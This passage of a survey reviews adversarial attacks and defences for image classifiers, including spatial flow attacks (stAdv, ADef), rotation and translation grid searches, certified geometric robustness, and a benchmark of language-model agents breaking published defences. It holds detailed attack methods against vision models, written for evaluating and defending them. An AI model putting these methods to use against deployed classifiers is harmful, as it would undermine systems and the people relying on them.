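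A benchmark needs a test that anyone can run in the same way on every defence. If the score depends on the attacker's skill and how many weeks they spend, a low score may only mean that a better attacker worked on that defence. Expert attention is also scarce, so most published defences will never get it. AutoAttack was meant to provide a standard test, and it mostly does for adversarially trained networks.

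The history of DiffPure gives evidence both for and against relying on a fixed attack suite. Specialists took more than two years to get the gradients right, and some made new mistakes in the process. But once Kassis and colleagues had exact gradients, they got most of their results by running AutoAttack. The expert work went into differentiating the defence correctly, and they released that part as a toolkit for similar defences. Evaluators can also standardise the number of draws and the rule for counting failures, but they can't specify in advance how to recognise that a new defence blocks the gradient in a new way. Attacks on detectors also needed a changed objective, which accurate differentiation alone would not have supplied.

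AI agents might take over some of this work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether large language models can break published defences without human help. Some defences in the benchmark are rewritten as homework-style exercises, while others use the original research code. The agent they designed broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. A stronger language model broke more of the real defences (21%) but fewer of the exercises (54%), so success on the exercises was a poor predictor of success on the original code.

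Those figures date from March 2025, so they are weak evidence about what agents can do now. Even a 21% success rate would be useful to someone checking many papers, because a working attack is easy to verify by running the defence on the altered images and measuring the changes. But when an agent breaks only about one in five defences, most of which are breakable, its failure to break a new one is almost no evidence that the new one is robust.

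*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) automates the check for warning signs by combining more than 50 attacks with a quick screen for gradient masking. Talluri reports that masking was present in 92% of the cases the screen flagged, and that a fast robustness index ranks networks much as AutoAttack does, with a rank correlation of at least 0.81. The 92% doesn't account for masked defences that the screen missed, which are the dangerous ones. Agreement with AutoAttack is also weak evidence for a defence like DiffPure, on which AutoAttack was wrong.

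## Spatially transformed examples against adversarially trained networks

Most of the attacks described so far change the colours of pixels. An attacker can instead move the pixels, bending the picture slightly, and many of the resulting images lie outside the L-infinity ball that PGD searches. In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) introduced one such attack, stAdv, which gives every pixel its own displacement. They report that it fooled PGD-trained networks on 28% to 50% of images, compared with 1% to 21% for Carlini-Wagner. These networks misread bent images, but the comparison is a poor measure of how much more vulnerable they are to movement than to recolouring, because Xiao and colleagues set no limit on the movement and probably didn't attack the defended networks directly.

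### A displacement for every pixel

stAdv gives each pixel of the new image the colour of a nearby point in the original. The flow vector (Δu, Δv) is the displacement from the pixel to that point, and the vectors for all pixels make up the flow field. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so the attacker chooses 2,048 numbers.

The point usually falls between pixels, so the attack averages the four pixels around it, giving closer ones more weight. This is bilinear interpolation:

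x′_i = Σ_q x_q · (1 − |u − u_q|) · (1 − |v − v_q|)

Here (u, v) is the point, and q runs over its four neighbours. If a pixel takes its colour from 0.3 pixels to the right and 0.2 pixels down, the weights are 0.56 for its own original value, 0.24 for the pixel to the right, 0.14 for the one below and 0.06 for the one diagonally below and to the right.

Suppose a black area (value 0) meets a white area (value 1), and the last black pixel takes its colour from a point 0.3 pixels further towards the white side. Its new value is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. This change is almost ten times the usual CIFAR-10 limit for PGD of 8/255, or about 0.031, although a person sees the same edge in nearly the same place. On MNIST, where the usual limit is 0.3, the change would just fall within the limit.

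Shifting a pixel within a patch of uniform colour changes nothing, because all four neighbours have the same value. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj et al., 2019) therefore describes flows as strong at edges and weak on flat backgrounds. Added noise can alter flat areas too, but it can't change a pixel at an edge as much as a flow can, because a flow can replace the pixel's value with its neighbour's.

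Interpolation also gives the attacker a gradient. As the displacement grows, the new pixel value changes at a rate equal to the difference between neighbouring pixels, which is 1 at the black-white edge and 0 in the flat patch. Multiplying this rate by the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel gives the gradient with respect to the displacement. The rate can jump at whole-pixel positions, where software uses the value from one side. If the attack copied the nearest pixel instead, a small displacement would usually change nothing and the gradient would be zero.

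### What stAdv minimises

Xiao and colleagues look for the flow field f that minimises

L_adv(x, f) + τ · L_flow(f)

L_adv is the Carlini-Wagner margin loss for a chosen target class, computed on the bent image with κ = 0. The second term penalises neighbouring pixels that move differently:

L_flow(f) = Σ_p Σ_{q next to p} √( (Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)² )

If one pixel moves by 0.3 while its four neighbours stay still, the sum rises by 2.4, because it counts each of the four pairs twice. At τ = 0.05, the setting for the main experiments, this adds 0.12 to the loss, so the move lowers the total loss only if it reduces the gap between the logits by more than 0.12. The penalty limits tearing and stretching but not distance, since it is zero when all the pixels move together, however far they go.

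One run goes as follows.

1. Start from some initial flow field.
2. Bend the image, run the network on it, and add up the margin loss and the weighted penalty.
3. Compute the gradient of the total with respect to every flow vector.
4. Update all the vectors with L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate how the slope is changing. A line search shortens any step that goes too far.
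5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then check whether the network gives the bent image the target label.

The original Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a suitable weight for each image, but here τ is fixed, so the attack can stop before the label changes. The effect of τ also depends on the scale of the network's logits. If one network's logits are ten times as large as another's, the same movement reduces the margin loss ten times as much for the same penalty, so the attacker can bend the image further.

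### Success rates with and without a defence

Xiao and colleagues tested three small MNIST networks and two residual networks for CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, with undefended networks in the second column and versions trained on PGD examples in the others. The L-infinity limits for the training examples were 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | stAdv, undefended | stAdv, PGD-trained | Carlini-Wagner, PGD-trained | FGSM, PGD-trained |
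|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 99.95% | 48.38% | 2.96% | 4.4% |
| MNIST, model B | 99.98% | 49.82% | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| MNIST, model C | 100% | 28.13% | 0.98% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 99.56% | 49.19% | 21.4% | 22.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34 | 98.84% | 31.6% | 13.9% | 14.9% |

They also tested networks trained on FGSM examples or with ensemble adversarial training, which uses examples made on other networks. stAdv succeeded on 29% to 50% of images against these networks, while neither pixel attack exceeded about 13%.

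Other groups have confirmed the high success rates on undefended networks. Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, rewrote stAdv and fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network on 97.3% of images. A student project by den Haan, He and colleagues, *Reproduction of Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, reached only 17.85% on model A, even counting any wrong label as a success. This is weak evidence against the attack, since the students had to guess the initial flow field and the optimiser's settings, which Xiao and colleagues left out of their description.

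### Where the pixel attacks' low scores came from

The pixel attacks succeeded far less often than they should have. When Madry and colleagues, who introduced PGD training, attacked their own CIFAR-10 network directly, FGSM caused errors on 43.9% of images and PGD with the margin loss on 53.2%. Xiao and colleagues took their Wide ResNet design from that team's public code, yet they report 14.9% for FGSM and 13.9% for Carlini-Wagner. The original network mislabels 12.7% of images without any attack.

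Targeted attacks succeed less often than untargeted ones, which could account for part of the gap. Xiao and colleagues define stAdv as a targeted attack, and all the examples they picture have a target class. But in describing the tests on defended networks, they don't say whether the attacks were targeted, or whether the success rates include images that the network misclassified even without the attack.

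The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on only 0.9% to 12% of images against FGSM-trained networks. Targeting is a poor explanation for this, because such networks often have little resistance to iterative attacks, so a direct Carlini-Wagner attack should usually reach its target. More likely, Xiao and colleagues made the examples on the undefended networks and then tested the defended ones on them. They write that they generated examples in the white-box setting and tested the defences "against these samples", which is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

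The error rates are consistent with transfer too. When the original team made examples on an undefended version of its network and tested them on the PGD-trained one, the error rate was 14.4% with FGSM and 14.0% with PGD, within half a percentage point of Xiao and colleagues' figures for FGSM and Carlini-Wagner. Transfer would also explain why single-step FGSM beat Carlini-Wagner on all five PGD-trained networks, since Carlini-Wagner examples made at κ = 0 transfer poorly.

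If this reading is right, the 28% to 50% for stAdv are also transfer rates. They would still be evidence that adversarially trained networks misclassify many spatially transformed images, and that these images transfer better than the pixel attacks' examples. But they would be weak evidence that stAdv is stronger than the pixel attacks when both have full access to the defended network. A direct stAdv attack might also have succeeded more often than the table suggests.

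Aydin and colleagues report the opposite ranking. On a PGD-trained ResNet-50, Carlini-Wagner succeeded on 68% of images, FGSM on 32% and stAdv on 27%. They give an L-infinity budget of 8/255 but do not explain how they applied it to stAdv, which has no such limit, or to Carlini-Wagner, which minimises L2 distance in the library they used. If they discarded stAdv images that exceeded 8/255, that alone could explain the attack's low score. They also contradict themselves about whether their CIFAR-10 attacks were targeted. Neither study establishes which attack is stronger on an adversarially trained network.

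### A penalty instead of a limit

FGSM's ε limits how much the attacker can change an image, whereas stAdv's τ only weights the penalty on uneven movement. In *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020) object that such a weight leaves the size of the distortion unclear and may need a different value for each dataset.

Xiao and colleagues report average flow sizes only for undefended networks, and without units. On CIFAR-10, the root-mean-square displacement is 0.0028. If the unit is one pixel, a typical shift would change even an edge between pure black and pure white by less than one of the 256 brightness levels, which is hard to reconcile with a success rate above 98%. If coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the image, a common convention, the displacement is about 0.04 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 pixels on MNIST.

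Xiao and colleagues never set a limit on the flow's total variation, the sum in L_flow, but later descriptions can make the attack look better controlled than it was. For example, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents the attacker as free to choose any flow whose total variation is at most ε, which would be a proper threat model.

Jordan and colleagues describe a simple way to compare penalised attacks with bounded ones, by setting a limit in advance and rejecting any example that exceeds it. Applying this to stAdv would give a success rate for each maximum displacement, much as a robustness curve does for each ε. The results still couldn't be plotted on the same axis as PGD's, because half a pixel of movement and a brightness change of 8/255 have no common scale. An evaluator has to judge separately whether each limit leaves the picture looking unchanged to a person.

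### What viewers noticed

Xiao and colleagues used human judgements of realism to justify stAdv. They showed 93 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk an original image beside its bent version for two seconds, then asked which looked more realistic. In 2,740 answers, the participants chose the bent image 47.01% of the time, with an uncertainty of 1.96 points. Guessing would give 50%, so they did slightly better than chance.

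This is good evidence that the images look natural at a glance, but not that people can't see the change, because a viewer may notice that two pictures differ without knowing which is the original. The study also didn't show participants the CIFAR-10 or MNIST images that fooled adversarially trained networks. The images it used measured 299 by 299 pixels, fooled an undefended network, and came from a search over τ for the smallest deformation that worked. A half-pixel displacement is much harder to see in an image of that size than in a 32 by 32 one.

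Viewers with more time noticed changes. Aydin and colleagues showed 77 participants pairs based on ten images, with no time limit, and asked whether the second picture was the same as the first or slightly distorted. Participants judged stAdv images to be the same 50.51% of the time, compared with 87.01% for exact copies. In a third study, *SSTA*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave about 20 participants 100 seconds per image and let them zoom in. These participants picked out more than 90% of the stAdv images.

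That last figure probably overstates how visible stAdv is. Both later studies measured distortion with LPIPS on images from the same ImageNet-style competition. The average for stAdv was 0.021 in Aydin and colleagues' study and 0.160 in Liu and colleagues'. The two groups attacked different networks at different image sizes, but Liu and colleagues seem to have bent the images much more than necessary. Each group was also promoting a rival attack.

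How much visibility matters depends on the threat model. An attacker whose picture only has to pass a moderator's two-second glance can use larger flows than one whose picture has to pass close inspection. A robustness test usually requires only that a person would still give the picture the same label, but none of the three studies asked participants for a label.

### The blur filter

Xiao and colleagues also tested stAdv against the 3 × 3 average filter that Carlini and Wagner had evaded in their study of detectors. The filter restored the right label for 59% to 80% of the MNIST examples and 45% to 50% of the CIFAR-10 examples. They summarise this as about 50%, compared with about 80% for Carlini-Wagner examples, and conclude that stAdv is more robust to the filter. But the 80% came from MNIST, and the filter also restored 79.7% of stAdv examples on one of their own MNIST networks, so the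 advantage is smaller than they suggest and disappears on that network.

An attacker who knows about the filter doesn't need this advantage. Xiao and colleagues added the filter to the network as an extra layer and ran stAdv on the combined model, and nearly every attack succeeded. Carlini and Wagner's attack had done the same, so knowing about the filter mattered more than whether the attack moved or recoloured pixels.

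### Flows with a maximum displacement

Jordan and colleagues set a hard limit instead of a penalty. On CIFAR-10, no pixel may take its colour from more than 1.6 pixels away in either direction, which is 5% of the image's width. The attack works like PGD but adjusts the flow vectors, projecting them back inside the limit after each step. It is untargeted and has full access to the network, so evaluators can report its result as a robust accuracy.

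Limiting how far each pixel moves doesn't guarantee a smooth distortion. Two neighbouring pixels may each move 1.6 pixels in opposite directions, which stAdv would penalize heavily. An attacker held to both a displacement limit and a smoothness limit would have less freedom than one held to either alone.

Jordan and colleagues also combined flows with pixel changes. They proved that for an image with both flat and high-contrast areas, the combination can produce images that neither attack can produce alone within its limit. An evaluator who runs PGD and a flow attack separately can therefore miss errors that appear only when the two are combined.

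Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, search for a small displacement without a penalty weight. Their attack applies DeepFool's linear steps to movement. It first works out how fast each pixel's movement would close the gap between the logits of the true class and a rival. If D_p is that rate for pixel p, the step is

displacement of p = ( gap / Σ_q |D_q|² ) · D_p

Suppose the gap is 3 and the squared rates add up to 60. Each pixel then moves by 0.05 times its own rate, and in a linear network the total effect would be 0.05 × 60 = 3, which closes the gap. The attack smooths the flow with a Gaussian filter, rescales it so that it would still close the gap, and bends the image. It then recalculates and repeats these steps until the label changes, which took between four and seven rounds on average.

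On undefended networks, ADef succeeded on about 99% or more of images. For ImageNet, Alaifari and colleagues counted a success only if no pixel moved more than 3 pixels, and the largest movement in each image averaged just under 0.6 pixels. On MNIST, where images are only 28 pixels wide, that average was between 1.1 and 1.2 pixels.

They then attacked two PGD-trained MNIST networks directly. The table gives the success rates, together with those for networks trained on ADef's own examples.

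| Network | Trained on | PGD attack | ADef attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-A | PGD examples | 5.81% | 6.67% |
| MNIST-A | ADef examples | 100% | 54.16% |
| MNIST-B | PGD examples | 5.84% | 20.35% |
| MNIST-B | ADef examples | 100% | 45.07% |

The first network has nearly the same error rate under both attacks, so PGD training protected it against ADef about as well as against PGD. The second was clearly more vulnerable to ADef than to PGD. It has the same layers as Xiao and colleagues' model C, on which stAdv succeeded 28.13% of the time. However, the two groups trained their networks separately, and their attacks differ in too many ways to compare the results closely.

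Training on deformed images gave no protection against PGD. Surprisingly, it also protected less against ADef than PGD training did. PGD's large budget of 0.3 on MNIST may explain part of this, since it already covers small movements at edges. ADef's low success rates on PGD-trained networks may also reflect a weak search, because it takes the shortest linear step it can find. Alaifari and colleagues did not run a second flow attack to check.

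### Flows in colour, in one object, or for every image

Later designs mostly try to make the movement harder to see. People notice errors in brightness more readily than errors in colour, so Aydin and colleagues split each image into one brightness channel and two colour channels and spatially distort only the colour channels. In one version, they write each displacement as tanh(f′), which keeps it below one pixel in each direction without a penalty.

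The version without this limit fooled an undefended network on 98.1% of CIFAR-10 images, and the limited version did so on 88.8%. The researchers had first removed 1,467 test images with too little colour. In their study without a time limit, participants mistook the colour-shifted images for exact copies 77.53% of the time. Against the PGD-trained ResNet-50, both versions succeeded on 67% of images, about as often as Carlini-Wagner.

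Converting the image to greyscale should remove this attack almost entirely, because the attack leaves the brightness channel unchanged apart from rounding and clipping. The researchers object that this lowers the network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 93.7% to 86.3%. But 86.3% would still be a large improvement for a network that otherwise misclassifies nearly every attacked image. The defence would protect only against colour shifts, since an attacker who knew about it could change brightness instead.

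Liu and colleagues bend only the most prominent object in the picture. A separate program outlines the object, and the attack searches for a flow inside the outline under a small limit. If the search fails, the attack enlarges the outlined region and adjusts the limit. The attack fooled five undefended ImageNet networks on at least 99.86% of images, and participants with 100 seconds per image judged 88.98% of the results to be unaltered. These success rates don't correspond to a single limit, because the limit varies from image to image.

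Zhang and colleagues look for a single flow field that works on every image. They train a generator to produce it, optionally with a fixed noise pattern. On CIFAR-10, noise of up to 0.04 per pixel fooled an undefended VGG19 network on 84.25% of images, and adding the flow raised this to 89.59%. Because the flow has to work on images with edges in different places, it can't be fitted to one object's outline as stAdv's flows are.

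They replace stAdv's penalty with a budget of 0.1 for the difference in movement between neighbouring pixels. They present this as a limit on every pair, but their formula averages over the image, so some pairs can exceed 0.1 if others stay below it. Shifting the whole image uses none of this budget, just as it adds nothing to stAdv's penalty.

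## Rotations and translations found by exhaustive search

Rotating and shifting a whole picture takes only three numbers, whereas a flow field takes thousands, so an attacker can try hundreds of combinations on every image without using a gradient. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tried 775 combinations per image and reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 93% to 3%. The same search reduced the accuracy of an MNIST network trained on PGD examples to 1%. When they searched with PGD-style gradient steps instead, the MNIST network's accuracy appeared to be 81%.

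### Three parameters and three searches

The attack turns the image by θ degrees about its centre, then moves it by δu pixels in one direction and δv in the other. A pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre, ends up at

u′ = u · cos θ − v · sin θ + δu

v′ = u · sin θ + v · cos θ + δv

Engstrom and colleagues allow rotations of up to 30° in either direction and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image size, or 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet. A 30° rotation moves a pixel at the edge of a CIFAR-10 image about 8 pixels, five times the limit that Jordan and colleagues put on their flows. As in stAdv, bilinear interpolation is used to compute colours between pixels. Any part of the frame left uncovered is filled with black.

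Engstrom and colleagues compare three ways of searching for a harmful setting.

- Gradient search starts from a random setting and takes 200 steps that increase the loss, each 1% of the allowed range. It works like PGD but adjusts the angle and the shifts instead of the pixel values.
- Grid search tries 31 angles and five shifts in each direction, or 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 settings. The attack succeeds if any of them causes an error.
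- Worst-of-k draws k settings at random and keeps the one on which the network does worst. The main experiments use k = 10.

Only gradient search needs the network's weights. The table gives the network's accuracy, in per cent, under each search and under a single random setting of rotation and translation.

| Network | Unmodified | One random setting | Gradient search | Worst of 10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
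| MNIST, ordinary | 99.31 | 94.23 | 79.84 | 73.32 | 26.02 |
| MNIST, PGD-trained | 98.65 | 88.02 | 81.23 | 51.18 | 1.20 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.62 | 60.93 | 62.69 | 20.13 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-trained | 80.21 | 58.33 | 33.24 | 19.38 | 6.02 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.96 | 63.39 | 63.12 | 47.83 | 31.42 |

PGD training against L-infinity changes gave almost no protection against rotations and shifts, and on MNIST it made the network more vulnerable to shifts. With shifts alone, the ordinary MNIST network kept 89.80% accuracy and the PGD-trained one kept 34.13%. With rotations alone, they kept 70.98% and 72.03%. A rotated digit usually lies far outside the L-infinity ball, so these results are consistent with the networks' L-infinity scores. They are better evidence than stAdv's success rates that such networks handle spatial changes badly, because the limits are fixed and the grid search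 ran on the defended network itself.

### Why following the gradient fails

On the ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, 200 gradient steps did about as well as one random rotation and translation. Trying ten random settings lowered accuracy more than gradient search did on all 13 networks in the full comparison, and losing to random sampling is a common sign of a faulty attack. On one ImageNet network, which was trained on randomly moved images, accuracy was 66.05% under gradient search and 65.96% with no attack. That network is slightly more accurate on randomly moved images than on unmodified ones, and gradient search starts from a random movement.

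Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift for a few images and found many low peaks, with wide flat areas on MNIST. An attack that climbs the loss from 3° may stop at a small peak at 6°, even if the network fails at 22°. A grid search tests 22° regardless of the slope in between. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that having so few parameters makes the problem worse. In pixel space, an attack that can't improve along one direction has thousands of others to try, but here it has only two others. Mądry and colleagues observed tightly clustered final losses with PGD, but this search shows no similar pattern.

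Gradient search might do better than these figures indicate, because Engstrom and colleagues describe runs from a single random start. Restarts would help, if only because each one tries another random rotation and translation. But four runs of 200 steps already need more forward passes through the network than searching the whole grid, and each step also needs a backward pass.

A PGD-style spatial attack can therefore badly overstate robustness. On the PGD-trained MNIST network, it did so by 80 points. A paper that reports spatial robustness based on a single gradient search may mislead readers more than one that doesn't report it.

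Random sampling works well when many settings fool the network. If a fifth of the allowed settings cause an error on an image, ten random draws will find one 89% of the time. If only 1% do, ten draws will find one about 10% of the time, while the grid contains seven or eight such settings on average. Engstrom and colleagues report that, of the MNIST images the ordinary network classifies correctly, about 10% are misclassified under at least a fifth of the grid's settings.

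### Padding, cropping and the label

Turning or shifting a picture pushes its corners out of the frame, so the network might fail because part of the object is missing. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues put each image on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was cut off, and trained new networks on the padded images. Cropping doesn't explain the failures, because grid search still reduced the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 6.55%. The ImageNet network's accuracy fell to 15.38%, about half of what it was under grid search without the canvas.

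The way an attack fills the empty areas left by rotation and translation affects measured accuracy. A CIFAR-10 network trained on randomly rotated and translated images with black filling kept 59.87% accuracy under a grid search with black filling, but only 40.55% when the attack used mirrored parts of the image instead. Networks trained with mirrored filling were weaker against black filling. Training on both kinds gave 56.95% accuracy against black filling and 52.60% against mirrored filling. An evaluator who tests only with the filling used in training may therefore overestimate the network's robustness.

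Engstrom and colleagues chose their limits to keep the images visually similar, but they report no test with human viewers. Their defended networks provide some indirect evidence that a 30° turn preserves the label. The best MNIST network kept 98.47% accuracy under grid search, which would be impossible if turning digits by 30° often made a 7 indistinguishable from a 1. For ImageNet, where the best result was 56%, this evidence covers only the images that the network still classified correctly.

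Larger movements are harder to defend against. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) considers shifts of up to 20 pixels on CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide, and fills the gap left behind by mirroring the image. Much of the original object can then leave the frame, with its reflection taking its place.

### Movement and pixel changes together

Engstrom and colleagues also combined PGD with rotations and shifts. The total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses, so if pixel changes alone lowered accuracy by 20 points and movement alone by 30, the two together would lower it by about 50. This pattern can hold only until accuracy reaches zero, and they show the result in graphs without giving the numbers.

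Li and colleagues tested a similar combination on an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 88.6% accuracy on unmodified images. Rotations of up to 30° reduced its accuracy to 21.4%. When the attacker could also change the brightness by up to 20%, accuracy fell to 9.0%, and adding a pixel change of L2 length 0.05 reduced it to 0.4%. That length is less than a third of what Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack needed on average for the easiest target class.

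### Training on the worst of ten, and voting

The obvious remedy is to augment the training data by rotating and shifting each image at random. Engstrom and colleagues also tried a rough version of adversarial training. For each image, they drew ten random combinations of rotation and shift and trained on the one with the highest loss. This requires ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each, so training takes about six times as long. Training on the worst combination in the full grid would take hundreds of times as long.

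Their third remedy leaves the network itself unchanged. It classifies several copies of the input image, each randomly rotated by up to 15° and shifted by up to 5%, and returns the most common label. The table gives percentage accuracy under grid search, first without this voting and then with it.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.02 → 18.80 | 2.82 → 7.85 | 31.42 → 40.21 |
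| Augmentation, up to 30° | 95.79 → 95.32 | 58.90 → 69.65 | 32.90 → 44.46 |
| Augmentation, up to 40° | 96.95 → 97.65 | 61.69 → 76.54 | 33.86 → 46.98 |
| Worst of ten, up to 30° | 97.32 → 96.95 | 69.17 → 77.33 | 52.76 → 56.45 |
| Worst of ten, up to 40° | 97.88 → 98.47 | 71.15 → 81.52 | 50.23 → 56.23 |

Augmentation nearly solves the problem on MNIST but hardly helps on ImageNet, where it also lowers accuracy on unmodified images from 75.96% to about 66%. Worst-of-ten training with rotations of up to 30° avoids that loss, with 76.14% accuracy on unmodified images.

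Engstrom and colleagues summarise the ImageNet result as 56% for their best model with voting and 34% for augmentation without it. With voting for both, the figures are 56% and 47%. Without voting, they are 53% and 34%. So most of the gain comes from the training, and voting helps the weaker networks more.

Training on a wider range than the attacker may use has an extra benefit when the prediction is a vote over transformed copies of the image. If the attacker rotates an image by 30° and one of the copies is rotated another 15°, the network has to classify an image rotated by 45°. This may be why voting on CIFAR-10 adds ten points after worst-of-ten training up to 40°, compared with eight after training up to 30°.

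Voting also makes the network's answers random, so it's unclear how to count failures, as it was with DiffPure. If a single wrong vote at any of 775 settings counts as a success for the attacker, some successes will be flukes that don't recur.

### Proving robustness between the grid points

Angles and shifts vary continuously, so a grid search can't rule out errors between its points, and a proof has to cover the whole range. Standard verifiers need a simple region that contains every possible image. The easiest one to compute lets each pixel take any value between its lowest and highest across all angles. But this region includes a huge number of images that no rotation produces, such as one with every pixel at its darkest.

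*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepG, a method that bounds each pixel's value above and below with linear functions of the rotation angle. DeepG finds the lower bound in three steps.

1. Sample some angles, compute the pixel's value at each, and fit a line that lies as close as possible to these values without going above any of them.
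2. Use a limit on how fast the value can change to bound how far it may dip below the line between samples.
3. Lower the line by that amount.

In DeepG's example, a pixel has values of 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44 at angles φ of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians. The first step gives the lower line 1.07 − 0.90φ. Between 0 and 45°, the bound on how far the pixel's value dips below this line is 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02, so DeepG lowers the line by 0.10 to 0.97 − 0.90φ. It finds the upper line the same way. A verifier then tries to prove that the network gives the right label to every image between the lines. DeepG also splits the range of angles into short intervals, because a curve stays closer to a straight line over a short distance.

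For rotations of up to 30° on MNIST, DeepG certified 87.8% of the correctly classified images, compared with 7.1% for the simpler region. For rotations of up to 10° on CIFAR-10, the figures were 87.8% and 28.4%. The CIFAR-10 network was only 71.2% accurate, so DeepG certified about 62.5% of all images.

Balunović and colleagues also tested how training affects certification against shifts of up to two pixels on MNIST. They certified 12.0% of images with ordinary training, 20.2% with L-infinity PGD training, 46.5% with augmentation, and 77.0% with augmentation and PGD training together. PGD training alone is a weak defence against shifts, but it is a useful addition to augmentation. It helps partly because the verifier handles the gap between the two lines as noise on each pixel, which PGD-trained networks tolerate well.

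*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) speeds up DeepG by replacing its repeated optimisation with formulas that a GPU can evaluate for all pixels at once. On MNIST, both versions certified 98% of the test images for rotations of up to 30°, split into one-degree intervals. The new version took 0.40 seconds per image and DeepG took 210.72, partly because DeepG ran on a CPU. On CIFAR-10, the new version certified 65% of images for rotations of up to 10°, and on TinyImageNet it certified 18% for rotations of up to 5°.

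Another approach is to train networks that are easy to certify. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) built a verifier fast enough to run during training and applied their method to autonomous driving. The verifier is fast because it uses cruder bounds. When Cohen and colleagues ran it on a CIFAR-10 network that had not been trained this way, it certified at most 23% of images for rotations of up to 10°, while their own method certified 65%.

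Li and colleagues' method, TSS, scales to full ImageNet images by certifying a "smoothed" classifier, which returns the most likely label when the input varies at random. For rotations, TSS computes the image at many closely spaced angles and bounds how much it can change between neighboring angles. If the smoothed classifier provably tolerates pixel changes larger than that bound at every sampled angle, its label stays the same over the whole range. The proof relies on random samples, so each certificate has a chance of being wrong, which they set at 0.1%.

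For rotations of up to 30°, TSS certified 63.6% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 10.6% for DeepG in the same paper, and 30.4% of ImageNet images. On ImageNet, smoothing greatly reduced accuracy on unaltered images. Under the strongest rotation attack tested, the smoothed ImageNet classifier kept 37.8% accuracy and an undefended network kept 37.0%. Smoothing provides a guaranteed minimum accuracy that the undefended network lacks, but it barely improved accuracy against the attacks tested.

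### Newer vision models

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, tested 18 ImageNet classifiers against rotations of up to 20°, translations of up to 22.4 pixels and scaling of up to 10%. Their search, GeoRobust, needs only the network's outputs. It divides the range of possible transformations into boxes, tests the centre of each, and subdivides the most promising ones.

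None of the 18 networks withstood the exhaustive search. A large BEiT transformer did best, with accuracy falling from 85.6% to 65.6%. A ResNet-50 fell from 78.4% to 54.0%, a standard vision transformer (ViT) from 81.4% to 41.2%, and a Swin transformer from 80.2% to 34.6%. An adversarially trained Inception v3 kept 30.6% accuracy, compared with 28.2% for the ordinary version, so adversarial training on pixel changes again gave little protection. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger networks tend to be more robust, but these networks also differ in design and training, and the ResNet-50 beat a large ViT that has more than ten times as many parameters.

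They also report lower "verified" accuracies, such as 58.2% for the large BEiT. GeoRobust uses the points it has tested to estimate how steeply the loss can change, but the loss may be steeper elsewhere, so these figures aren't proofs in the same sense as DeepG's.

Tests of this kind remain uncommon. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), a survey, finds that evaluations of defences focus on a limited range of attacks and recommends adding spatially distorted inputs. *What DINO saw* (2026) includes a small test of DINOv2, a widely used image model, on labelling each part of a picture. The model's score fell from 0.762 to 0.456 when the picture was rotated by 90° but hardly changed when the picture was shifted. The rotation and shift were both fixed, so the test doesn't measure the worst case.

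A network's design can remove much of its sensitivity to shifts. Many networks shrink an image by keeping only some of its values, and a small shift changes which ones they keep. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, searched all whole-pixel shifts of up to six pixels on ImageNet. Pixels that left one side of the image reappeared on the other. The worst shift reduced the accuracy of the transformer XCiT-Small from 82.0% to 70.9%. A version that adapts its choice of values to the image stayed at 81.3%, but fell to 78.2% in a second search, which covered shifts of up to three pixels in half-pixel steps. Michaeli and Soudry's own version, which filters out fine detail before shrinking the image, had 81.3% accuracy in the first search and 81.1% in the second.

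The two modified networks would have looked equally robust in a test that used only whole-pixel shifts. The filtered network also did best on more realistic shifts, in which part of the scene leaves the frame. It took 487 hours to train, compared with 69 for the original network.

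## Benchmarks that test many kinds of perturbation

PGD training protects a network well against small pixel changes but poorly against bent or rotated images. Each study behind that finding tested one or two kinds of movement, within limits its researchers chose. Several groups have since built benchmarks that run many kinds of attack on the same networks. In these benchmarks, training against changes inside an L-infinity ball also helps against changes outside it, but much less. Networks also rank differently than they do under L-infinity attacks, and the ranking depends partly on which attacks the designers picked.

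### Putting different attacks on one scale

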